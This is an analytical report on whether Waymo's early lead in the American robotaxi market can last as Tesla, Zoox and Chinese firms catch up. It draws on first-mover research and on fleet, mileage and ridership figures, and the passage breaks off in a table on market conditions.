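# Does an Early Lead in Driverless Cars Last Once Rivals Catch Up?

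## What is a first-mover advantage, and who was first in driverless cars?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human responsible for driving it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was the first American company to open a robotaxi service to the general public, around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Its competitors now include the carmaker Tesla, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, and Chinese firms such as the search company Baidu. As their vehicles approach Waymo's in ability, it becomes less clear what Waymo still gains from starting early.

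A first-mover advantage is the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. Strictly, a market has only one first mover, but Lieberman (2010) notes in *First Mover Advantage* that researchers often count several early firms as pioneers, because they entered at nearly the same time or because nobody can establish the exact dates. Firms that enter later are followers. A fast follower enters after the pioneer has shown that the market exists, but before the pioneer has had time to grow and entrench itself.

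The benefit can be profit, market share or survival. Lieberman and Montgomery point out in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* that profit is the most meaningful of these, but that most studies use market share because it is the easiest to measure. A company can hold most of a market and still lose money on every sale. A start-up can also make money for its founders without surviving. The founders of Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi developer, sold it to General Motors in 2016, eight years before General Motors stopped funding the business. The result also depends on when the benefit is measured. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study in which pioneers earned more than followers for 12 to 14 years and less after that, and Waymo's public driverless service is only six years old.

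It is harder to show that moving first caused a company's lead than to measure the lead. A pioneer may do well because it was already a strong firm, and strong firms may be more willing to pioneer. Alphabet had money, engineers and detailed street maps before Waymo sold any rides, so Waymo might have reached part of its present position even with a later start. To isolate the effect of moving first, a study would have to compare Waymo's results with those it would have had if it had waited, which nobody can observe. In 2023, the strategy researchers Richard Makadok and Kubilay Cirik proposed that studies try to estimate this unobserved outcome, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

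### Where an early lead comes from, and what erodes it

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught "be first" more or less as a rule. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, then both at Stanford, reviewed the research on pioneering firms in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). According to UCLA Anderson Review, they found sloppy study designs and inconsistent terms and methods. For example, samples of supposed pioneers included many followers that had entered after the real pioneer failed. They also identified three mechanisms by which being first could help: leadership in technology, early control of scarce assets, and buyers' switching costs. They added network effects a decade later. They think people should be suspicious of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't include a mechanism.

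Technology protects a pioneer only if the pioneer can keep it proprietary, through patents, secrecy, or learning faster than its rivals. Samsung did this in memory chips by entering each new generation before its competitors, charging high prices while it had little competition, and reinvesting the profits in the next generation. The equivalent in driverless cars would be data-enabled learning, where a company improves its product by learning from the data that the product's use produces.

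Scarce assets include raw materials, good locations and a place in customers' minds. Discount grocers that came early to Trondheim, Norway, kept an advantage over later chains even though the stores were much alike. It is unclear how much taking such assets early matters in general. Lieberman writes in an encyclopedia entry that it seldom gives a large advantage in practice, but his later chapter with Montgomery singles out customers' perceptions as potentially the most important asset of this kind. Waymo has at least some hold on those perceptions. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) describes the robotaxi market as almost synonymous with Waymo's name. Permits and well-placed depots may also be scarce assets.

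A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or convenience by changing supplier. Airlines create one with frequent-flyer programs. But a robotaxi passenger can usually change supplier by opening another app. Many people already have both Uber and Lyft on their phones, and economists call this use of competing services multi-homing. Where multi-homing is common, a pioneer has to compete for each trip on price and waiting time.

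A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. On the auction site eBay, buyers attract sellers, whose listings attract more buyers. In a ride-hailing app, more riders justify more cars, which shorten the wait for everyone. Network effects can also cause a pioneer to fail. The first color television system, from the American broadcaster CBS, failed largely because existing black-and-white sets could not receive its broadcasts. RCA's later system, which was compatible with those sets, succeeded.

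Lieberman and Montgomery give equal attention to why followers often do better, beginning with free-riding. The pioneer pays for research, infrastructure and teaching customers what the product is, and other firms get some of the benefit free or cheaply, which economists call a spillover. Spillovers happen when engineers change employers, researchers publish papers, and competitors take products apart. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and had duplicated 60 percent of them within four years.

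Followers also face less uncertainty, because they can wait to see which technical approach works and what customers want, while the pioneer has to guess. Foss (2007), in *Why the Strong May Be Late*, describes how Britain's EMI introduced the first commercially viable CAT scanner in 1972, although it was a minor company in medical imaging. General Electric, which was much stronger in that field, overtook it in 1977, and EMI left the business two years later.

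Sometimes a change in technology lets rivals enter the market. Digital Equipment Corporation succeeded as the pioneer of the minicomputer, then failed when personal computers replaced it. Finally, pioneers suffer from inertia because they have money tied up in existing equipment, they hesitate to undercut products that still sell, and their organizations grow rigid. The rayon maker American Viscose, for example, did not recognize that polyester could replace rayon.

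These disadvantages affect some kinds of firm more than others. Lieberman and Montgomery report the common advice that large established companies should be fast followers because they already own complementary assets. These are the things a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as factories, distribution or customers. Start-ups lack them and so have more reason to go first. Driverless cars fit this pattern loosely. Alphabet was rich but had never built cars or run taxis, so in some respects it entered this market like a start-up. Tesla entered later and already had working car factories.

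The chapter also distinguishes imitation from substitution. When technology changes slowly, the main threat to a pioneer is that rivals will copy its product. The greater threat in a fast-changing market is a different product that does the job better or more cheaply, and a lead in the old approach gives little protection against it. Robotaxi companies face both threats because their designs differ.

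### How a driverless car works

A driverless car repeats a cycle many times a second. It records its surroundings with cameras, usually radar, and in most robotaxis lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software combines these readings, often with a detailed map, to work out where the car is and what is around it. It then predicts what each nearby car, cyclist or pedestrian is likely to do over the next few seconds. A planning program compares possible paths, chooses one that is safe, legal and reasonably comfortable, and turns it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. When the car cannot resolve a situation, such as a road crew waving traffic into the wrong lane, it can request remote assistance from a person in an operations center, who typically answers a question or suggests a route while the car still does the driving. Tesla takes a different approach. S&P Global's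 *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* describes it as cameras plus "end-to-end" AI, which means that a trained network turns camera images more or less directly into driving commands, without separate hand-built stages.

From the passenger seat, driver assistance can look the same as driverless operation, because the car steers and brakes in both. With driver assistance, a human stays responsible and must watch the road to catch the system's mistakes. A driverless car has no safety driver or monitor on board, so the system has to handle rare events by itself, or at least bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers call ordinary driver assistance Level 2 and driverless operation within a limited area Level 4, after a scale from the standards body SAE International. A robotaxi service with an employee on board falls between these, since the employee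 can still prevent an accident. Companies have often announced such services as robotaxi launches, so it is easy to mistake their launch dates for the start of driverless service.

### The order of entry

The technology came out of universities. In the 1980s Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues in Munich built a van that steered itself along an empty motorway. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later held a series of races for driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the first race, held in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. A Stanford car won the second in October 2005, and a car from Carnegie Mellon University won the Urban Challenge, which added traffic and intersections, in November 2007. Google hired leading members of both teams and started its own project in 2009.

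In October 2015 the project gave Steve Mahan, who is blind, a ride through Austin, Texas, in a small prototype with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Waymo (2020), in *Waymo is opening its fully driverless service to the general public in Phoenix*, calls this the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads, which is true only if you exclude earlier rides with an engineer at the wheel. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and the next year it began carrying selected "early riders" around Phoenix. Korosec (2017), in *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, reported that in November 2017 Waymo became the first company to run cars on public roads with nobody behind the wheel.

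A commercial service took longer. Waymo launched its Waymo One app in late 2018 with a safety driver in every car, according to New Atlas. A few hundred early riders began traveling without a safety driver in the summer of 2019, after signing nondisclosure agreements, according to The Star's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides for all Arizona customers* (2020). Even in 2020, only 5 to 10 percent of Waymo's rides were driverless. The company opened driverless rides to the public on October 8 of that year.

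Others followed within two years. Baidu opened its Apollo Go service to the public in 2020 with safety drivers, and in August 2022 it received permits to charge for rides with no staff in the car in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. Cruise began offering the public driverless rides in San Francisco in February 2022 and started charging for them that June. By December 2022, Waymo was also carrying the public without drivers in San Francisco and to the Phoenix airport, according to *Wheels up for Waymo as we expand* (Waymo, 2022).

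Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, at a flat fare of $4.20 (Condon, 2025, *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*). It had about ten cars, served only invited customers, and had an employee in the passenger seat of each car as a safety monitor. The first rides without a monitor came seven months later, on January 22, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*). Tesla's head of AI acknowledged in a post that only "a few" cars ran this way at first (Claims Journal, 2026). By August 2026 the whole Austin fleet appeared to be driverless, though Bonk (2026) reported this cautiously in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

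Zoox instead uses a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. On September 10, 2025, it began offering free rides in Las Vegas between a limited set of approved stops (Mathews, 2025, *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*). It could not charge for rides until federal regulators gave permission in the summer of 2026.

| Company | First app service with staff in the car | First public rides with no staff in the car |
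|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Late 2018, Phoenix area | October 2020, Phoenix area |
| Cruise | None for the public | February 2022, San Francisco |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | 2020, Changsha | August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing |
| Zoox | None for the public | September 2025, Las Vegas |
| Tesla | June 2025, Austin (by invitation) | January 2026, Austin (a few cars) |

The dates give a rough idea of how much time a follower saves. Waymo took somewhat over half a year to go from its first staffed app service to driverless rides for selected customers, and about 22 months to open those rides to everyone. Tesla took seven months to remove the monitor from a few cars and, if the August reports are right, about 14 months to do so across Austin. Tesla was faster, but not by much. The comparison leaves out the years of development that each company needed beforehand, and it does not show that the two services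 were equally safe or covered comparable areas.

### First in what?

Lieberman and Montgomery recommend asking, before anything else, what a firm was first to do. It can be first to develop a technology, sell a product, or build up the market for that product, and there is no reason to expect the same reward for each. Researchers usually date a firm's entry from its first commercial product.

Research groups in Munich, Stanford and Pittsburgh pioneered the technology, but none of them became a taxi company. Waymo was the first to sell driverless rides, charging its early riders in the year before it opened to the public. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Launch Robotaxi Rides to Public in Las Vegas* (2025), Zoox was the first in the United States to offer public rides in a purpose-built robotaxi without driver controls. Waymo was also the first American company to reach large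 scale, and it was still far ahead of Tesla in September 2026, when TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla's unsupervised driving at one million miles and Waymo's lead at 200 million.

Which company was first also depends on the place. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of premium gin, where Gordon's was the pioneer in Britain and Beefeater in the United States. In San Francisco, Cruise opened driverless rides to the public before Waymo did, and began charging for them more than a year earlier. Waymo was operating in Austin before Tesla; some of Tesla's first customers saw several driverless Waymos go past while they waited for a car, according to Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*. In China, Baidu was among the early entrants and Waymo does not compete. If the benefits of being early are mostly local, such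 as short waiting times or a good depot, then companies have to earn them again in each new city, and Waymo's early start in Phoenix matters less than its date suggests. Benefits that come from the software would carry over from one city to the next.

Who counts as first depends as much on how the market is defined as on where it is. Researchers still disagree about whether Xerox was a pioneer, because it was the first to sell plain-paper copiers but a late entrant to copying as a whole. Similarly, Waymo pioneered driverless rides but started selling rides through an app years after Uber, when most of its potential customers were already using another service. Tesla had sold driver assistance to private owners for years before it carried a taxi passenger. By the usual convention, Waymo is the pioneer in American robotaxis, Cruise was a fast follower, and Tesla and Zoox are later followers,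 each backed by a large business or a rich parent company.

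## How large are the leads today in the United States and China?

At the end of 2026, Waymo is far ahead of its American rivals on the available national measures. It has about three and a half times as many vehicles as Tesla and at least 27 times as many driverless miles. Zoox has only about 100 vehicles. Waymo's lead is less clear city by city, because Tesla has put most of its cars in Texas and Florida, where it may already have more cars than Waymo. In China, Baidu was ahead in rides in late 2025, while its smaller rivals were quickly adding vehicles.

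### Waymo's rides

The best ride counts come from California, where robotaxi companies report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month in the state so far. That is about 51,000 rides a day, or 357,000 a week. Waymo has no paid competition in California, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

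National figures are vaguer, because Waymo gives them only occasionally and in round numbers. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, has collected them: 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, more than 400,000 in early February 2026, and 500,000 in late March. The official figure has barely changed since. On November 17 a Waymo spokesperson put it at "over half a million", which was already true in the spring. Alphabet's chief executive discussed Waymo's newest vehicle on the July earnings call but gave no weekly ride count (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and the October call didn't include one either.

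In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo wrote that it had passed a million rides a month in spring 2025 and was on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026. One of its two chief executives repeated the target to Bloomberg, according to Levin in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. With a few weeks left in 2026, Waymo has publicly confirmed only a little over half that many weekly rides.

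Waymo probably gives more than half a million rides a week. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown of Waymo's fleet by city, with about 2,100 of roughly 3,800 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere carried as many passengers as those in California, Waymo would give about 650,000 rides a week nationally. This estimate may be too high, since cars in newly opened cities may be less busy. But FutureSearch estimates a similar 550,000 to 700,000, based on the growth in miles and vehicles, and considers a million by the end of the year highly improbable.

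Herger's own guess is 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, which would put Waymo close to its target. The guess starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area. That figure can't be right if Waymo gave 1.53 million monthly rides in all of California, with a sizable share in Los Angeles. In *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, the research firm Sacra estimates about 250,000 weekly rides in San Francisco, 90,000 in Los Angeles and 100,000 in Phoenix. The two California figures add up to 340,000 a week, close to the state's count.

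### Waymo's vehicles, cities and miles

The most reliable vehicle counts come from safety recalls. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, but the company must still tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how many vehicles it covers. Waymo's count is exact because it owns all its vehicles, as it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November 2026, Waymo recalled its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

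Recall counts can be higher than other fleet figures, perhaps because they include cars that can drive themselves but don't yet carry passengers. For example, S&P Global (2025) put Waymo's fleet at roughly 2,500 in November 2025, but a recall that Waymo completed that month covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Growth rates are therefore reliable only when both fleet counts come from the same kind of source.

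Sources disagree even on how many cities Waymo serves. On November 17, 2026, Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reported 15 American cities, while Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reported 13 operating areas the same day. One source of confusion is whether to count San Jose separately from San Francisco. City counts also don't show how much coverage varies. Waymo serves about 350 square miles around Phoenix, but in October it described its Las Vegas area as only 24 square miles, with access still opening gradually.

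News reports usually understate Waymo's lead by putting its total at 200 million driverless miles. Waymo's safety analysis, published in September, covers more than 270 million through the end of June. FutureSearch reports that the fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter and 6 million a week by late November. If Waymo has averaged 5 million a week since June, its total would now be about 380 million.

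### Tesla and Zoox

On December 2, 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether this total includes rides with a safety monitor or testing before the service opened. The one million miles Tesla announced on September 3 were all unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

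Tesla's 10 million miles may not all be driverless. For that to be true, its driverless total would have had to grow by about 19 percent a week for the 13 weeks between the two announcements. This is possible, since the total grew about that fast between late July and early September, but such a rate gets harder to sustain as the total grows. Tesla also used the word "unsupervised" in September but only "autonomous" in December. It is therefore safer to treat 10 million as an upper limit on Tesla's driverless miles. Waymo's confirmed total is 27 times that limit, and the real ratio is probably larger.

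The estimate of more than 1,300 vehicles in Tesla's fleet is also uncertain. Kothari takes it from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public data with reports from its users. The site's count can miss cars nobody has reported or include cars Tesla has withdrawn. It may also include cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla still had a monitor in every car in September. By then Tesla was giving driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

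Zoox is at a much earlier stage. It had about 100 vehicles in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). It charges passengers in Las Vegas, but its San Francisco rides are free while it waits for state permits. Federal regulators have allowed Zoox to deploy up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, which would be more than Waymo has now. To reach that limit, Zoox would need a fleet about 50 times as large as it had in September.

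| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | Over 270 million by June 30, 2026, per Waymo | Over 1 million by September 3, 2026, per James; at most about 10 million by December 2, from the total in Kothari | Not available |
| Vehicles | 4,488 in November 2026, per Rivers | More than 1,300 in December 2026, partly crowd-sourced, per Kothari | About 100 in September 2026, per TechSpot |
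| Cities with driverless rides | 15 in November 2026, per Technopolis News | 6 in September 2026, per James | 2 in September 2026, per TechSpot |
| Paid rides | Over 500,000 a week in November 2026, per FutureSearch | Not available | Total not available; paid service only in Las Vegas in September 2026, per TechSpot |

### The lead in shared cities

To the extent that the benefits of being early are local, fleet size in each city matters more than the national total. The table below combines Herger's fleet figures with James's list of cities where Tesla runs driverless cars, both from September 2026.

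| City | Waymo vehicles | Waymo service area (square miles) | Tesla driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Over 1,200 | Over 330 | No |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 | No |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 | No |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 | Yes |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 | No |
| Miami | Over 200 | 100 | Yes |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 60 | No |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | Yes |
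| Orlando | Over 50 | 60 | Yes |
| Houston | Over 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Tampa | Dozens | 50 | Yes |
| San Antonio | Dozens | Over 60 | No |
| Denver | Dozens | 60 | No |
| San Diego | Dozens | 50 | No |

About two thirds of Waymo's cars were in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where Tesla had no driverless service. In the six cities where both companies gave driverless rides, Waymo had somewhat more than 700 cars, or about a fifth of its fleet. Kothari writes that the vast majority of Tesla's 1,300 robotaxis are in Texas and Florida. If so, Tesla probably has more cars than Waymo in the cities where they compete, even if Waymo's fleet has grown somewhat since September.

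But Waymo seems to get much more driving out of each car. Tesla averaged at most 700,000 driverless miles a week between its September and December announcements, and that assumes all 10 million miles were driverless. Waymo was driving 6 million a week by late November, roughly nine times the mileage with three and a half times the vehicles. The comparison is a little unfair to Tesla, because its fleet was growing and may have been driving well above that average by the end of the period. Still, the size of Tesla's fleet probably overstates how much service passengers get from it.

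### Who is growing faster?

Waymo and Tesla are adding cars at a similar pace, so Waymo's lead of about 3,000 vehicles has probably changed little. Going by its recalls, Waymo added about 1,400 vehicles in the year to November 2026, an increase of 46 percent. Tesla has added about 1,300 in the 18 months since its launch in June 2025, probably most of them in the past year. Tesla is growing much faster in percentage terms, with more than a hundred times as many cars as at launch, because it started with almost none.

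The gap in miles is still widening. Waymo was driving just over 4 million miles a week in March, according to Waymo (2026), and about 50% more by late November. The increase alone is larger than the most Tesla could have averaged per week over the fall.

Kothari compares Tesla favorably with Waymo, which needed ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and one more year for the next 10 million. Tesla reached 10 million about 18 months after launching its service. But Waymo's ten years were mostly research, and Tesla's 18 months exclude its development before the launch, so the comparison suggests only that a follower can expand quickly once it has a working product.

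Waymo's growth in rides has slowed, at least in California. Hubbard finds that Waymo gave 4.08 million rides there in the third quarter of 2026, 3 percent fewer than in the second. Weekly rides fell from a high of 330,400 in April to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August. They then rose to 357,000 in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent more than in April. Waymo's national rides had doubled in the 11 months to March 2026.

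Part of the summer dip was probably temporary. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and rides recovered after they returned. But it stopped freeway rides again in November, this time nationwide, after an order from California. This could reduce ridership in the last months of the year.

Mileage is a poor measure of ridership during such periods. Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, even though it gave fewer rides, because its cars drove more without passengers. So the 50 percent rise in its national mileage since spring doesn't mean it carries 50 percent more people. Waymo's reported area in California also more than tripled in the third quarter, but Hubbard takes this to show where Waymo intends to operate, since the company had only just received permission to expand and planned to do so gradually.

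### Share of ride-hailing spending

Waymo has most of the American robotaxi market, but robotaxis are still a small part of ride-hailing. The research firm YipitData estimates market shares from gross bookings, the total value of rides ordered. In June 2026 it put Waymo's share of ride-hailing at 15 percent in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix. The highest shares in recent months were 16, 17 and 19 percent, respectively. Darth Sahara (2026), who cites these figures from Business Insider in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* on the Russian technology site iXBT, stresses that they are outside estimates rather than audited results.

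The drop in Waymo's estimated market share from 27 to 15 percent is not good evidence that it is losing customers, because the two figures may not cover the same area. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) reported that Waymo had 27 percent of the San Francisco market. The investment firm BOND reproduced the earlier YipitData series, which rose from zero to 27 percent between August 2023 and April 2025, and labeled it as covering only the "San Francisco Operating Zone". Waymo has expanded its territory since then. If the newer estimate includes suburbs where Waymo has just started, its share could fall even while its total rides increase.

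YipitData estimates market share from the emailed receipts of a panel of more than a million American email accounts that make purchases each month. The panel should be large enough to give a rough share in a large city, but a month-to-month change of one or two points may be noise.

Waymo could gain share without taking trips from Uber. YipitData followed 268 established Uber customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent, close to the 13.2 percent drop among Uber customers in the same cities who never tried Waymo. The Waymo users' total ride-hailing trips rose by 11 percent, which suggests that they mostly used Waymo for additional trips. The sample is small and consists of early adopters who used Uber unusually often, so later customers may behave differently.

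### China, the Gulf and Europe

The Chinese companies report to investors every quarter. The figures below come from their 2025 announcements, so they are about a year older than the American figures, and the companies' ranking may have changed since.

Among Chinese companies, Baidu led in rides. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, it reported 3.1 million driverless rides on Apollo Go, about three times as many as a year earlier, with a peak of more than 250,000 a week in October. Waymo was providing between 250,000 and 400,000 rides a week at the time, so Baidu was close to Waymo's scale, although the two companies did not compete for the same passengers.

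Baidu's lead in vehicles was smaller. Baidu said in May 2025 that it had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles. Pony.ai, founded by former Baidu engineers, had fewer than 300 robotaxis at the start of that year and 961 by late November, and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide, based in Guangzhou, reported almost 750 robotaxis around the same time. Its more widely quoted total of over 1,600 vehicles also includes buses, delivery vans and street sweepers. Despite Baidu's earlier start, Pony.ai's fleet had come close to Baidu's May figure by November.

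WeRide had the strongest early position in the Gulf, despite having fewer robotaxis than Baidu or Pony.ai. It started commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi with Uber in November 2025, while Baidu was also preparing services in the region. Europe had no comparable leader then, and most projects there were still tests or small pilots. Waymo has since announced that it is preparing for a service in Madrid.

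## How often do market pioneers keep their lead?

Researchers have compared pioneers with followers in hundreds of markets, and their results depend heavily on which firms they count and what they measure. Pioneers usually have a larger market share than the followers still in business. But in the best-known study that included failed pioneers, almost half of pioneers had disappeared and only one in nine still led its market.

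### The early studies

Much of the early evidence came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database in which companies described their own business units. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) summarizes other researchers' findings from it. Among 371 consumer-goods businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, early followers 17 percent and late entrants 12 percent. Pioneers also averaged 29 percent in a sample of 1,209 industrial businesses. Almost half of all pioneers led their markets.

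Other studies also found that early brands tend to keep an advantage. One study of consumer brands estimated that the second brand to enter a market would get 71 percent of the pioneer's share, and the third 58 percent. The trade magazine Advertising Age found that 19 of 25 brands that led their categories in 1923 still led in 1983. Even among money market funds, which are easy to copy, a study cited by Lieberman and Montgomery found that the first firm to enter had an average share of 29 percent, compared with 19 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third.

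Golder and Tellis, then at the University of Southern California, doubted that these studies had found the real pioneers. In PIMS, 52 percent of businesses called themselves pioneers, including several competitors in the same market. A business counted as a pioneer if one respondent said it had been "one of the pioneers", sometimes decades after the event. The Advertising Age list starts with brands that were already ahead in 1923, so it shows that leaders often last, not that pioneers do. Kodak led the camera market in both years, but it entered 49 years after the first cameras went on sale.

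### Counting the pioneers that failed

Survivor bias occurs when failures are missing from the data. Suppose ten companies each pioneer a different market. Five fail and are missing from the records, and the other five each end up with 20 percent of their market. The pioneers' failure rate is 50 percent, and their average market share is 10 percent if the failures count as zero. A researcher who sees only the survivors will conclude that pioneers never fail and that their average share is 20 percent.

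The error gets worse if followers take the missing pioneers' places. Say that five successful followers, each with 30 percent of its own market, come to think of themselves as the pioneers. The researcher again counts ten "pioneers", and their average share is now 25 percent.

To find failed pioneers, Golder and Tellis read what people had written while each market was still forming. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books, and covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Old sources can differ greatly from what people remember later. For example, a 1960s magazine described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer in restaurant franchising and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants, a description most people today would guess referred to McDonald's.

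Golder and Tellis defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell a product in the category. They counted it as a failure if it stopped selling there under its original brand name, even if its founders had sold the company for a large sum. In 14 categories, such as soap and flour, the product was too old for them to identify the first seller. Of the pioneers in the other 36 categories, 17 (47 percent) had failed. Pioneers had an average market share of 10 percent, or 19 percent counting only survivors. Earlier studies had found an average of roughly 30 percent, and leaving out the failures explains about half of the gap between that figure and 10 percent. They think most of the rest comes from misidentified pioneers.

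In the same study, early leaders did far better than pioneers. Early leaders were the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market around 1990 | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. The firms that led around 1990 had entered an average of 20 years after the pioneer, or 11 years in the postwar markets. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to their willingness to spend heavily on building the market. Remington Rand sold the first mainframe computer in 1951. IBM entered the market in 1953 and dominated it by 1955.

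Waymo could belong in either column of the table. It pioneered American robotaxis, and if the market's rapid growth has already begun, it is also the early leader. Slightly more than half of such firms kept their lead. If that growth is still to come and the market will be much larger than today's few thousand cars, Waymo may be closer to Remington Rand. Waymo's rides doubled in the 11 months to March 2026, which supports the view that rapid growth has begun. It may still lie ahead, though, because robotaxis are a small part of ride-hailing and Waymo's growth in California has since slowed.

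Even established leaders don't keep their lead indefinitely. Golder, Julie Irwin and Debanjan Mitra followed the leading brands in 125 categories between 1921 and 2010. Half of those brands lost the lead within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and type of product, according to a summary by the advertising research group ARF. Brands that lost the lead almost never regained it.

The 47 percent failure rate doesn't predict whether a particular pioneer will fail. Golder and Tellis didn't choose their 36 categories at random. They took 12 from the Advertising Age list of long-lasting leaders and picked seven more because they had famous pioneers, which probably favored pioneers overall. How they defined markets is a more serious problem. Lieberman and Montgomery, for example, object that they counted Xerox as a follower. If markets were defined more narrowly, more pioneers would count as successful.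 Golder and Tellis answer that if every niche counts as a market, every leader is the pioneer of something, and nobody can test the claim that pioneers succeed.

### Market share and profit give different answers

VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, tested whether the choice of method was producing the advantage. They analyzed which features of earlier statistical tests were associated with finding one. Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, report that 54 of 66 tests had supported a first-mover advantage.

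Tests were much more likely to find an advantage for pioneers if they measured market share rather than profit or survival, studied individually selected industries, or ignored how strong the competing firms were. VanderWerf and Mahon's data suggest that a test with none of these three features would find an advantage no more often than expected by chance.

Market share favors pioneers partly because the first seller has 100 percent of the market until a rival arrives, whether or not its business is good. Share also changes slowly. In the mobile-phone data that Gomez and colleagues studied, a firm's past market share predicted its current share more strongly than its past profit margin predicted its current margin. A pioneer can therefore look secure for some time after its profits start to shrink.

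VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that survivor bias affected the results, which is hard to reconcile with Golder and Tellis's findings. The explanation may be that a study can include only recorded failures. If the earliest firms are missing from the usual databases, adding the known failures would change little. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Lieberman still considers the missing pioneers an unsolved problem.

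Boulding and Christen (2003) found in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* that pioneers earn more than followers for 12 to 14 years and less after that. Using the PIMS data, they confirmed that pioneers had an advantage with customers. But pioneers also had higher costs, which outweighed the extra demand over the long run. This held for both consumer and industrial goods.

They also found three conditions that helped pioneers: patent protection, a strong market position, and customers who learned little. Together, these could keep a pioneer's profits above its rivals' permanently. Waymo has a strong market position, but it is less likely to benefit from the third condition, since a passenger can try a competing robotaxi for the price of one ride.

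Adding 12 to 14 years to Waymo's public launch in October 2020, which gives 2032 to 2034, would be a poor way to predict when its advantage will run out. PIMS contains only businesses that survived, and many of the businesses it counts as pioneers were probably early followers. Competitors also arrive sooner than they used to. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the first competitor took an average of almost 33 years to appear around 1900, but only 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Cruise opened its driverless rides to the public 16 months after Waymo did.

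### How fast the market and the technology change

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in 2005 that the average result for pioneers matters less than the conditions pioneers face. The two conditions they considered were how quickly the technology improves and how quickly the market grows.

Rapid technological change can make a pioneer's knowledge obsolete. It may also require new suppliers, which gives rivals a chance to get ones as good as the pioneer's. Customers have to consider a new product anyway, so they have less reason to stay with the pioneer. Rapid market growth helps followers by bringing in customers who have never bought from the pioneer, so a follower can get large without taking anyone else's business. The pioneer may also be unable to serve every new group of customers at once.

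Combining the two conditions gives four situations. The table follows Lieberman and Montgomery's summary of the scheme.

| Situation | Technology | Market | Example | Prospects for the pioneer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm waters | Slow | Slow | Scotch tape | A lasting lead is possible if something protects it |
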